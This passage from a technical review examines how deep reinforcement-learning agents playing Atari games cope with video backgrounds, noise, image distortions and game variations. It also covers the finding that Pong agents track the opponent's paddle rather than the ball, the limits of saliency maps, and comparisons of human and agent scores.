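At the end of the Freeway sequence, however, the fine-tuned network had a normalised average score of only 0.21 over the seven modes. Sun and colleagues' method trains a second network to preserve what the agent learned on each mode, and that network averaged 0.90. A single network of this design can therefore play all seven modes well, but ordinary training on one mode after another didn't produce one that did.

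## Video backgrounds, noise and whole-image distortions

Researchers have put videos behind the game, added random noise, and shifted, rotated or brightened every frame. These whole-image changes leave the rules the same, whereas most cartridge variants change the rules as well as the picture. Researchers can also apply the same change to any game and increase its strength in small steps.

### Driving videos behind the game

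In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) argued that Atari games are too simple to represent the real world, since the original code of some takes up less than 100 kilobytes. To make the images more varied, they replaced the background with videos of driving cars from Kinetics, a public video dataset.

Their program replaced every exactly black pixel (0, 0, 0) with the pixel at the same place in a video frame. It used consecutive frames from a randomly chosen video, so the background moved smoothly. The images then went through the usual conversion to grey, shrinking and stacking. Most of the 16 games they chose have black backgrounds, which makes this masking easy, but the program can't tell a black background from a black object, so it would replace both.

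Zhang and colleagues trained PPO, A2C, DQN and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that limits the size of each update. They trained each algorithm separately on the ordinary games and on the games with video, with five runs in each case. The experiment therefore measured how well an agent can learn a game with a distracting background, not zero-shot performance. Training and testing used the same 840 videos, so the results don't show how agents cope with unfamiliar footage.

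The paper gives the Atari results as learning curves, without a table of scores. With video backgrounds, agents failed completely in some games and did only slightly worse in others. In four games, the researchers also trained agents with a background of random noise that changed every frame. Agents did best with the black background and worst with video. With noise, they did about as well as with black, or worse. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR scored almost as well with noise as with black, but far lower with video. In the space shooter Beam Rider, no algorithm learned a good policy with either noise or video.

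Video is probably harder for agents than noise because its changes don't cancel out in the network's first layer. Each filter there adds up 256 weighted brightness values, and independent random errors largely cancel in such a sum. The pixels of a passing car instead change together and form moving edges like those of a game object.

Some of the loss may come from the video backgrounds making the games harder for any player. In greyscale, a patch of road can have the same brightness as a ball and hide it for a moment. Zhang and colleagues didn't test people on these games, so it is unclear how much worse a good human player would do.

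A small loss is also hard to interpret, because an agent that ignores the screen won't be affected by changes to it. The researchers found this problem in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move simulated bodies. When they replaced the entire image with noise, PPO and A2C learned policies as good as those learned from the real image. The researchers therefore left these tasks out of their proposed benchmark and recommended testing other tasks with pure noise. This test would also be useful in Freeway, where an agent can score well just by walking straight up.

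### Random noise and types of algorithm

Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a zero-shot test with noise. They had collected agents trained with seven algorithms:

- DQN and two of its descendants, Rainbow and Ape-X, which choose actions by estimating their value
- A2C and IMPALA, which learn a policy directly from reward
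- ES and Deep GA, evolutionary methods that make random changes to a network's weights and favour the changes that score well.

All seven used the filter layers of the standard 2015 network, so IMPALA had a smaller network than in Blüml and colleagues' tests. Such and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength to the agents' input in 13 games and averaged the scores over three training runs.

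As the noise grew, the algorithms that represent a policy directly lost a smaller share of their original scores than the value-based ones. Such and colleagues caution that the value-based agents scored higher overall. An agent that falls from 10,000 points to 5,000 loses a larger share of its score than one that falls from 1,000 to 800, but it is still the better player. The researchers planned to repeat the comparison with agents of equal skill. They also excluded three games when measuring scores relative to each algorithm's original score, because at least one algorithm scored below random play in those games even without noise.

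The difference in skill could explain the result. In Seaquest, A2C and both evolutionary methods settled on the same poor strategy. A simple strategy may need little information from the screen, so noise would disrupt it less.

Tolerance of noise also doesn't predict tolerance of new colours. PPO learns a policy directly, yet its performance fell slightly more than DQN's when Breakout's paddle and ball turned red.

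### Shifts, rotation, blur and brightness

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents on distortions that a faulty camera or display might produce. The agents used Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values. Korkmaz applied six changes in five games:

- brightness and contrast, which turn a pixel's value s into αs + β
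- median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of a surrounding square of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels
- rotation by 1.4 to 5 degrees
- a shift of at most two pixels in each direction
- a change of perspective that moves the image's corners by up to one to three pixels
- compression artefacts, the blocks and ripples seen in low-quality image files.

Korkmaz measured the damage as

impact = (C − D) / (C − M)

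where C is the score on clean images, D the score on distorted ones, and M the lowest possible score in the game. An impact of 0 means no loss and 1 means the lowest possible score. The last row gives the impact of adversarial noise, a pattern of tiny pixel changes computed to make a particular network choose worse actions.

| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
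| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Adversarial noise | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

In Pong, the agent lost every match 21–0 when the image shifted two pixels along one axis and one pixel along the other. In River Raid, every change except compression reduced the agent's score to below 1,000, which is worse than the roughly 1,500 earned by random play.

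The shifts are the clearest evidence of a learned weakness. They move all objects together, so the distances between objects stay the same and a person could play as before. The network is more sensitive because its first filters move across the image four pixels at a time, so a one-pixel shift changes the filters' responses instead of only moving them. The 512-unit layer adds to this sensitivity because it has separate weights for each location.

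The brightness results are not equally informative because some changes were much more severe than others. In James Bond, Korkmaz used α = 0.9 and β = 20, which raises black from 0 to 20, a very dark grey, and a brightness of 110 to 119. The agent lost 91% of its score after this mild change. In River Raid, Korkmaz used α = 2.4 and β = −275, which makes any brightness below about 115 negative. If the software sets negative values to 0, everything below that brightness turns black, and some objects may disappear.

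Blur raises the same problem in Pong, where the ball covers only about one pixel by one and a half after shrinking. A 3 by 3 median filter keeps a bright spot only if it fills at least five of the nine pixels. If the blur acted on the shrunken image, it would have almost erased the ball, and no policy could have played well. The study did not test this by training agents on the distorted images.

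Korkmaz calls the changes visually imperceptible, based partly on a measure that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. Blurring Pong produced a distance of 0.035 on this measure, compared with 0.61 for adversarial noise. The measure approximates human judgement, but it may give little weight to a ball one pixel wide.

The strength of each change also differed between games. For example, the rotation was 1.4 degrees in Bank Heist and 5 degrees in Time Pilot. The table therefore shows that some small changes do great harm in each game, but not that a typical small change would.

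### Agents trained to resist adversarial noise

Adversarial noise can be faint. In the Atari tests in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the strongest noise could only shift each pixel of a white bar in Pong from a brightness of 236 to somewhere between 221 and 251, which hardly changes what the frame means to a person.

Adversarial noise shows that some harmful change exists close to the original image, but it is a worst case that random noise would almost never match. Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports that in three games random noise had an impact of only 0.02 to 0.06 on agents trained to resist adversarial noise, while noise computed for a different, ordinary agent had an impact of 0.40 to 1.00 on them. Shifts and brightness changes fall between random and adversarial noise, because they alter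 the image systematically but are not computed from the network's weights.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) introduced a training method called SA-DQN and tested it on four Atari games. It adds a penalty whenever a small change to the pixels could make a different action look best. Korkmaz's 2023 study tested its Double DQN version, SA-DDQN, and a similar method, RADIAL, on the same distortions as the ordinary agents. The table gives their impact, with lower numbers meaning less damage:

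| Change | Bank Heist, ordinary | Bank Heist, SA-DDQN | Bank Heist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
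| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Korkmaz concludes that ordinary agents are more robust to natural changes than agents trained against adversarial noise. This table only weakly supports that conclusion, because nearly every agent's performance collapsed and the largest difference favours an agent trained against adversarial noise. When Bank Heist was blurred, SA-DDQN lost almost nothing, while the ordinary agent lost 98%.

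Varying the strength of each change gives better evidence. Raising brightness by 3.1 to 20 wiped out almost all of the adversarially trained agent's performance but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. Korkmaz found the ordinary agents more robust across a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression settings.

Korkmaz attributes this to the scale of the patterns. Adversarial noise mostly adds fine detail, while a change of brightness affects broad areas, so training against adversarial noise may leave an agent more vulnerable to brightness changes. An agent that has learned to ignore fine detail should also cope well with blur, which removes it. SA-DDQN's result in Bank Heist fits this idea, but RADIAL's doesn't.

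### Comparing whole-image and single-object changes

Shifting or brightening the whole image can reveal that an agent depends on the picture's exact position or overall brightness. Recolouring one object can't distinguish this dependence from dependence on the object's own appearance. Increasing the distortion in steps also shows where an agent starts to fail. An agent that copes with a brightness change of 5 but not 20 is more robust than one that fails at 3, even if both score zero at the strongest setting.

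Changing the whole image can't show which object the agent no longer detects. When River Raid's brightness changes, the agent may miss the banks, the enemies or its own jet. Recolouring objects separately can narrow this down. Tests in Breakout did this by changing the bricks separately from the paddle and ball.

Tests that change individual game elements and tests that change the whole image would be most informative on the same agents. DQN did much worse in Space Invaders when only the shields moved by one pixel. Moving the whole screen by one pixel would keep the shields aligned with the player and the aliens. An agent that failed both tests would probably depend on where the shields appear on the screen, while one that failed only when the shields moved alone would more likely depend on their position relative to other objects. Korkmaz used different agents from Blüml and colleagues,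 and Korkmaz's five games don't include Space Invaders.

### Data augmentation

The most common remedy is data augmentation, which means training an agent on randomly altered copies of its images so that it can't rely on one exact appearance. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two widely used forms. Random convolution passes the image through a filter with random weights, which changes its colours. Random overlay blends the image s with an unrelated photograph ŝ in equal parts:

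altered image = 0.5s + 0.5ŝ

Random convolution works better against new colours and random overlay works better against video backgrounds, so an agent mainly learns to ignore the kind of change it was trained on. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for rotation. On images rotated by a large angle, a simulated walking figure scored 133 with a standard method and 729 with a method that used rotated and shifted images in training, although the second score varied widely between runs.

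On Atari, researchers have mostly used augmentation to speed up learning of the ordinary games. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) reports scores after 100,000 steps in these games, but does not test altered versions. Augmentation raised DQN's score from 7.3 to 16.1 in Breakout and from −1.8 to 6.0 in Boxing, but lowered it from 590 to 452 in Assault.

Augmentation can also remove information that the agent needs. *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that random shifts harmed performance in the Atari game Gravitar, and that shifting only a tenth of the images solved the problem. *KAGE-Bench* (2026), which uses a platform game, shows that random cropping can cut the player's character out of the image, and that random shifts make it hard to judge the distance to a cliff.

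### Latent-space methods and the move away from Atari

Other methods work on the latent representation, the list of numbers that a network's visual layers pass to its later layers. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) examined how this list changes when a game looks different. They trained agents on a simple platform game with a fixed appearance, then changed the background, added objects resembling the player, or changed how the player looked.

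The new images mostly moved the representation along directions in which it had already varied during training. The ten main directions of that variation accounted for 85% to 96% of the shift in the average representation. The later layers therefore received unusual combinations of familiar signals. This fits Gamrian and Goldberg's finding that a Breakout agent's policy still worked once a translator had restored the picture.

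Zelezetsky and colleagues then added noise along those directions during training:

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢσᵢεᵢvᵢ

Here z is the original representation, vᵢ is one of the main directions, σᵢ is how much the representation normally varies along it, εᵢ is a random number, and pᵢ sets the strength. The method raised the return on the changed platform game by up to 20% compared with PPO. Noise spread evenly over all directions made agents worse.

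They also tested the method on five games from Procgen, a collection whose levels a program generates at random, and on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. They didn't test it on Atari, which is typical of recent work:

- Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of visual change. Their method averaged 778 on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies to control, where the next best scored 752. On four robot-arm tasks, it scored 132 against 92.
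- Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026), in *StarWM*, used video backgrounds in the DeepMind Control Suite and a test environment of their own with a single changing shape.
- *Contrastive World Models* (2026) also put Kinetics videos behind DeepMind Control tasks.
- *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) changed the background in a simulated pushing task. Its method lost at most 2.6% of its performance, while the one it was compared with lost 10% to 40%.

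None of these results includes a score on an altered Atari game. Work on natural-video backgrounds began partly on Atari but soon moved to simulated bodies. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) is typical in using ordinary Atari games to measure learning speed and adding video backgrounds only in the DeepMind Control Suite. *R3L* (2024) is an exception. It used Zhang, Wu and Pineau's software to give Breakout, Boxing and Pong plain backgrounds in different colours, and tested whether one trained agent's visual layers could work with another's decision layers.

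It is therefore unknown whether the newer methods would help an agent with a red boxer or a red paddle. Zelezetsky and colleagues found that their method helped less when they inverted all the colours, because the inversion moved the representation in directions that had hardly varied in training. The red boxer could be similarly hard if its new colour reverses its contrast with the floor.

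## Pong: agents that track the opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left one. A side that misses the ball loses the point. In the main test of Pong agents, every object looks the same as in training and only the opponent's movement changes.

### How the shortcut works

According to Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, the opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and that the correlation between the two heights is above 99%.

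To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball will arrive. It can do this by tracking the ball or by keeping level with the opponent's paddle, which is at nearly the same height as the ball. In the original game, both methods lead to almost the same movements and reward, so training gives the agent little reason to prefer tracking the ball.

The opponent's paddle may also be easier to detect. After preprocessing, the ball is barely larger than a pixel, and it can be anywhere on the court. The paddle is much larger and only moves up and down in one column. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues suggest that the ball is also harder to detect because the game draws it with a flicker. The flicker matters less for pixel agents, because their preprocessing usually combines two successive frames.

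An agent that tracks the opponent instead of the ball can still win nearly every point. The opponent is bad at catching steep shots, and the angle of a shot depends on which part of the paddle hits the ball. The agent could therefore stay slightly above or below the opponent's height and hit steep shots without locating the ball precisely.

The researchers discovered the shortcut in an agent that receives a list of objects instead of pixels and chooses its moves with a readable decision tree. The tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. A pixel agent has no such tree, so the researchers had to change the game to test whether the agent used the same shortcut.

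### Hiding and freezing the opponent

In one test, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues gave this version to PPO agents that had trained on the original game for 20 million frames. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, and DQN agents' scores dropped similarly. An agent that received a list of objects without the opponent learned to play both versions, so the task was still possible.

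However, hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar to the agent. In StarGunner, i-DQN lost most of its score when the mountains disappeared, although they have no obvious role in the game. A Pong agent could also fail simply because the opponent is missing from the picture, even if it never used the opponent to locate the ball.

The other test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it while the ball approaches the agent. HackAtari keeps writing the opponent's previous height back into the console's memory, so the opponent's paddle stays where it was when it returned the ball. When the agent hits the ball back, HackAtari stops doing this and the opponent follows the ball again.

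The opponent's height therefore stops matching the ball's height just when the agent needs to know where the ball is. The change should also make the game easier. Normally, the opponent keeps following the ball's height as the ball travels to the agent's side, so it is already at about the right height when the agent hits the ball. A frozen opponent often has further to move. The amateur players scored slightly better against it than in the original game.

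### Scores against the frozen opponent

The table shows each agent's score on the original game and then against the frozen opponent, with the performance change (PC) in brackets. All PC values use a random-play score of −20.62. The 40-million-frame results come from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, and the 200-million-frame results come from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues.

| Algorithm | 40M frames, no sticky actions | 40M frames, sticky actions | 200M frames, sticky actions |
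|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21 → 3.4 (−0.42) | 16.6 → −3.9 (−0.55) | 19 → −15 (−0.86) |
| C51 | 20.8 → 18 (−0.07) | 10.8 → 1.3 (−0.30) | 5 → −13 (−0.70) |
| M-DQN | – | 17.4 → −6.9 (−0.64) | 20 → −16 (−0.89) |
| PPO | 21 → −4.4 (−0.61) | 16.9 → −7.1 (−0.64) | 18 → −15 (−0.85) |
| i-DQN | – | – | 19 → −18 (−0.93) |
| IMPALA | – | – | 9 → 6 (−0.10) |

Of the six agents trained for 200 million frames, five lost between 70% and 93% of their lead over random play. The sixth, IMPALA, saw its score fall only from 9 to 6, and the confidence intervals overlap, so it may have lost nothing. IMPALA was weaker than four of the other agents on the original game, so greater skill at ordinary Pong can't explain its advantage here.

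An agent with a score of −15 still wins about six points per match, as one would expect if it copies the opponent's height. Such an agent catches balls that the opponent returns almost horizontally, because they arrive near the height where the opponent stopped, but it misses steeper returns. Hiding the opponent removes this partial clue, which fits the larger drop to the level of random play.

C51 seems to be an exception in the companion study. Without sticky actions, it kept 18 of its nearly 21 points. With them, its loss grew from 7% to 30% and its score on the original game halved, so much of its play depended on exact timing. Without sticky actions, it might have won many points by repeating a sequence of moves that also works against the frozen opponent. If so, its score of 18 is weak evidence that it tracked the ball.

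Sticky actions made almost no difference to PPO, which lost 61% without them and 64% with them. They also can't explain why C51 lost 30% in one study and 70% in the other, since both tests used sticky actions. The studies may have used different versions of the C51 agents, which could also help explain why the agents' Breakout scores differed.

All four algorithms tested in both studies lost more after the longer training. This could mean that agents depend more on the opponent's habits the longer they play against it. However, the PPO agents in the first HackAtari study, which trained for only 10 million frames, had their score fall from 16.0 to −12.6. This loss of about 79% is larger than PPO's loss after 40 million frames, so the loss doesn't grow steadily with training.

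### Training against the frozen opponent

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also trained new PPO agents against the frozen opponent. These agents scored 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 that ordinary PPO agents scored on the original game.

This control shows that PPO can learn to play the frozen version well from the small grey images, even when the opponent's height no longer matches that of the approaching ball. The failures were therefore not caused by the difficulty of the frozen version, a lack of information in the images or a limit of the network. The newly trained agents presumably relied more on the ball.

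The control shows that the original agents failed because of what they learned in the original game, not because of a limit in the algorithm or the input. It doesn't show what they had learned. They might have copied the opponent's height, combined it with the ball's position, or learned a routine that works only against an opponent that keeps moving.

### Why saliency maps missed the problem

A saliency map is an image that marks the parts of the screen with the most influence on a network's output. One common method blurs a small patch of the screen and measures how much the output changes:

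saliency of a patch = ‖f(I) − f(I′)‖

Here I is the original image, I′ is the image with the patch blurred, f is the network's output, and the bars stand for the size of the difference. Repeating this for patches across the screen produces the map. Other methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or cover a whole object with the background colour.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made such maps for PPO and DQN agents playing ordinary Pong. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked reassuring, because a good human player would also watch all three, using the opponent's position to help decide where to aim.

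The saliency maps may have been correct, since the opponent's paddle did influence the agents. But they can't show whether an agent looks at the opponent to aim past it or to locate the ball, because blurring the paddle would change the output in both cases. A mark on the ball is just as ambiguous, since the agent may use the ball's height to position its own paddle or may only use the ball to tell which way play is moving.

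In 2017, Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to study a Pong agent and reported that it attended to "very little besides its own paddle: not even the ball" while preparing a shot. They suspected that it had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this opponent. This was a good reason to test the agent against a different opponent, but Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, list the claim as one with no experiment to support it.

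### Testing explanations based on saliency maps

Such untested claims were common. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. In 40 of these claims, the researchers went beyond describing the agent's focus and explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. In one experiment, researchers added a pellet to Ms. Pac-Man next to a route that the agent had followed in training. The agent didn't eat the pellet and continued with its usual moves.

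Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own, using A2C agents with the standard 2015 network. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. Toybox draws each image from the changed game state, whereas blurring a patch can create an image that the game would never produce.

In Breakout, a player can score quickly by clearing a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind the wall. The maps marked the tunnel strongly, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. If it had, the mark should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, the mark became weaker in some positions and stronger in others, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The mark therefore depended on the tunnel's location, and the agent had not learned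 a general rule about tunnels.

In Amidar, the maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, by resetting it to zero at intervals, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it at one value, or making it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died earlier, but the marks on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the marks, measured by covering objects, was only 0.04 to 0.27.

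In Amidar, an enemy's distance from the player had no clear effect on its saliency. Enemies had seemed to stand out more on the saliency maps when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for danger. But over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak and varied by enemy, from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation was between −0.06 and 0.04.

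The score experiment is the most informative because it measured both the maps and the agent's play. It showed that the agent depended on the displayed score, which has no role in the rules, and that the maps were almost no help in predicting how much a given change would hurt the agent's play. The other two experiments only checked whether the maps changed as the explanations predicted. Their results weaken those explanations but don't establish how the agent aimed or avoided enemies. The three experiments covered only one algorithm and two games, but a few counterexamples are enough to show that a plausible reading of a map can be wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers should then test by experiment.

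### Whether the agents ignore the ball

If an agent's score collapses when the opponent is frozen, this shows that its success depended on how the opponent normally moves. A saliency map can't establish this, because it measures how the output responds to altered pixels, not whether the agent can still play.

The collapse doesn't prove that the agent ignored the ball, however. Suppose an agent aims its paddle at a weighted average of the ball's height b and the opponent's height o:

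target = w × b + (1 − w) × o

In the original game, b and o are nearly equal, so every value of w between 0 and 1 gives almost the same target and the same reward. Now suppose the opponent freezes and the ball arrives 40 pixels away from its height. If the agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels above and below its centre, the results are:

| Weight on the ball, w | Distance between target and ball | Result |
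|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 pixels | Miss |
| 0.5 | 20 pixels | Miss |
| 0.75 | 10 pixels | Miss |
| 0.9 | 4 pixels | Catch |

In this simplified example, an agent that gives the ball three times the weight it gives the opponent still misses. A score of −15 could therefore come from an agent that ignores the ball or from one that mostly follows it.

Freezing the opponent also has side effects. The opponent starts its next move from an unusual place, so it may return the ball at unusual heights and angles. The agent's four stacked images show a motionless opponent while the ball approaches, which was probably rare in training. Atrey and colleagues call a change "fat-hand" when it unintentionally alters other relevant parts of the game.

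Hiding the opponent has a different side effect from freezing it, because it removes an object from the picture but leaves the opponent's movement unchanged. PPO and DQN agents failed both tests, although the researchers mostly used separately trained agents for each test. The simplest explanation for both failures is that the agents depend on the opponent's position. PPO agents with object-masked input lost much less against the frozen opponent, which suggests that agents can avoid this shortcut.

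A more precise test would keep the opponent a fixed distance above the ball while the ball approaches the agent. HackAtari can already move the opponent's paddle, so this should need only a small change to the existing edit. A rise of the full distance in the agent's paddle would mean the agent was following the opponent, and no rise would mean it was following the ball. A rise of a quarter of the distance would suggest a weight of about 0.75 on the ball, which can't be worked out from the match score alone.

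## People and agents on the same simplified games

Pong agents lost most of their skill in a version of the game that people found slightly easier. Blüml and colleagues built their 2025 study around this kind of mismatch. Earlier robustness tests mostly made games harder, so an agent's lower score may reflect only the extra difficulty, which would lower people's scores too. When people do as well as before or better, difficulty is a poor explanation for a sharp drop in an agent's score, and they conclude that the agent relied on a shortcut.

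The argument needs good evidence that people's scores don't fall when the game is changed. It also assumes that a change which is no harder for people is no harder for an agent that has properly learned the original game. There is reason to doubt this, because people start with a lot of knowledge that no Atari agent has.

### Two groups of human players

The first HackAtari study, from 2024, included a small test with at least three players. Delfosse and colleagues let them practise randomly chosen games until they felt comfortable. Each person then played the original game for five minutes and, immediately afterwards, the variation, which they had never seen. Scores varied very widely. In Space Invaders without shields, people averaged 726 points with a standard deviation of 616.

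The 2025 study was much bigger, covering 15 games with one variation each. Players recruited online practised and then played two test periods, one on the original game and one on the variation. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept data from 128, but the main text gives the number as 134. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions, but either figure means only about nine people per game if each person played one.

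The games were Amidar, Asterix, Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, River Raid, Seaquest, Space Invaders and StarGunner. In a poster on the study, Blüml and colleagues sort the variations into strict simplifications and changes that leave the difficulty the same.

Only some of the study's changes to these games test how players respond to appearance. The red boxer and Breakout's red paddle and ball are purely visual changes. New sprites in Amidar, new colours in River Raid and missing mountains in StarGunner also seem to leave the rules unchanged. Turning Asterix into Obelix seems to change the rules as well as the appearance, because random play scores much higher in the changed game. Moving the shields in Space Invaders or the player in Bowling changes the layout, and the variations of Pong, Freeway, Frostbite and Kangaroo either remove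 objects or change how they move.

People's average scores rose slightly under both of the two clearest visual changes. The Boxing result is weak evidence that people cope well with a new colour, though, because they scored below random play with either colour and so showed no skill that the change could have disrupted.

Low scores cause a similar problem in Pong, where the amateurs were only slightly better than random play on the original game, so their scores could not fall much. They had also practised more by the time they played the variation, which could hide a small increase in difficulty. A second group that played the original game in both test periods would show how much people improve from practice alone.

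These weaknesses matter less where agents fail completely. Practice could turn a small loss into a small gain for people, but it is hard to believe that a few minutes of it would hide the effect if a red paddle made Breakout nearly unplayable for them.

### How much the agents lost

Blüml and colleagues combined the agents' results over 17 games. The poster gives the average drop for each algorithm in human-normalised score:

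| Algorithm | Drop in human-normalised score |
|---|---|
| M-DQN | 1.4 |
| C51 | 1.4 |
| DQN | 1.3 |
| PPO | 1.2 |
| i-DQN | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | 0.5 |

The scores of five of the six algorithms therefore fell by at least the gap between the human reference and random play. These algorithms may still have ended above random play, since they may have started well above the human reference.

IMPALA's scores fell half as much as i-DQN's and less than half as much as any other algorithm's. This may be partly because it started with lower scores than DQN and PPO in the original versions of some games, such as Pong and Asterix. But it also kept nearly all of its score in several games where it had started out strong, such as Boxing with the boxers' positions swapped.

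IMPALA did as badly as the other agents with a red boxer and in recoloured River Raid, so its smaller average loss doesn't show that it copes with new colours. Because the overall figures combine changes to colours, positions and rules, they don't measure sensitivity to appearance.

They also hide some large gains. In Asterix with Obelix, C51's performance change was +957% and IMPALA's was +7,064%. In a mean over 17 games, this one result would have made IMPALA look hugely improved, though it probably has more to do with the altered scoring than with IMPALA's grasp of the game.

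### Stopped cars and still ice

In one Freeway variation, the cars are visible but don't move, so the chicken can cross safely. IMPALA did about as well as the amateurs. Other agents had trouble, and Blüml and colleagues cite crossing a road with no moving cars on their project page as a simple task that agents fail.

A possible reason is that an agent has learned to wait when a car is close to its path. This works when cars are moving, because the car soon leaves, but if the cars are parked, waiting could keep the chicken in place for the rest of the game. The agent's four stacked images would also show a road with no motion, which it never saw in training.

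Stopping the cars in Freeway also makes the game easier for an agent that is still learning, although it can make a trained agent play worse. Delfosse and colleagues found that C51 could not learn the ordinary game in 10 million steps without the usual frame skipping, because it had to cross all ten lanes before it received any reward. With the cars stopped, it found rewards in less than a million steps. When they trained it for 7 million steps on this version and then for 3 million on the ordinary one, it learned first to reach the top and then to avoid cars.

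In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice to collect material for an igloo, and loses a life by falling into the water. One variation holds the ice still. The next table gives the 2024 results for this and three other gameplay changes. In the Freeway row, the cars keep moving but travel in line with one another.

| Variation | People, original → variation | PPO, original → zero-shot | PPO trained on variation | Random play on variation |
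|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, still ice | 4,916 → 29,360 | 313 → 265 | 991 | 59 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,592 → 6,149 | 2,312 → 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 640 → 726 | 724 → 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Freeway, aligned cars | 21.7 → 22.4 | 31.4 → 20.4 | 29.1 | 0 |

Keeping the ice still raised people's scores sixfold, while PPO's score fell by only about 15%. Newly trained agents scored three times as much with still ice as PPO had on the original game, which it played poorly. PPO failed here mainly by not taking advantage of an easier game, and measuring only drops in score would barely detect that.

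PPO agents trained on the original maze kept only a fifth of their score in the new one. The new maze is no harder for PPO to learn, since PPO scored about the same on either maze when it trained there. Delfosse and colleagues infer that the agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. But an agent that had never learned to recognise walls in unfamiliar places would fail in the same way, so the result could come from either a memorised route or a visual problem.

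### Games in which the reward disappears

The largest gaps between people and agents come from Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, but these gaps are the least convincing evidence of shortcuts. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo climbing to the top of the level to rescue her joey while monkeys throw coconuts at her. Without monkeys and coconuts, people scored about five times as much as before, while PPO scored 0. In Donkey Kong without barrels, people reached 50,000 points and PPO again scored 0.

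Delfosse and colleagues ended each game at 50,000 points because their changes had removed the usual cause of death. The standard deviation of 0 indicates that every player reached this cap. People could therefore finish the level repeatedly, but the capped score doesn't measure how much they had improved.

PPO also scored 0 in both games after training on the variation itself. These scores are exceptions to Delfosse and colleagues' statement that PPO and C51 consistently mastered the changes they trained on. They also weaken the simplification argument for these games, because an agent that had learned nothing from the original game did no better than one that had.

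Rare rewards are the likely cause. In the original Kangaroo, agents earned 4.5 times as much by fighting the monkeys as by pursuing the goal in the game's manual. Without the monkeys, an agent must climb a long way to reach the next reward, and an untrained agent that moves more or less at random may never get there.

Another variation also removes the enemies but starts the kangaroo on a randomly chosen floor, sometimes close to the joey. PPO agents learned to reach the joey in this version. The images and the network were therefore good enough, which supports the explanation that the first reward had been too far away. PPO had the same trouble in Seaquest without enemies, where it could earn points only by collecting six divers and bringing them to the surface.

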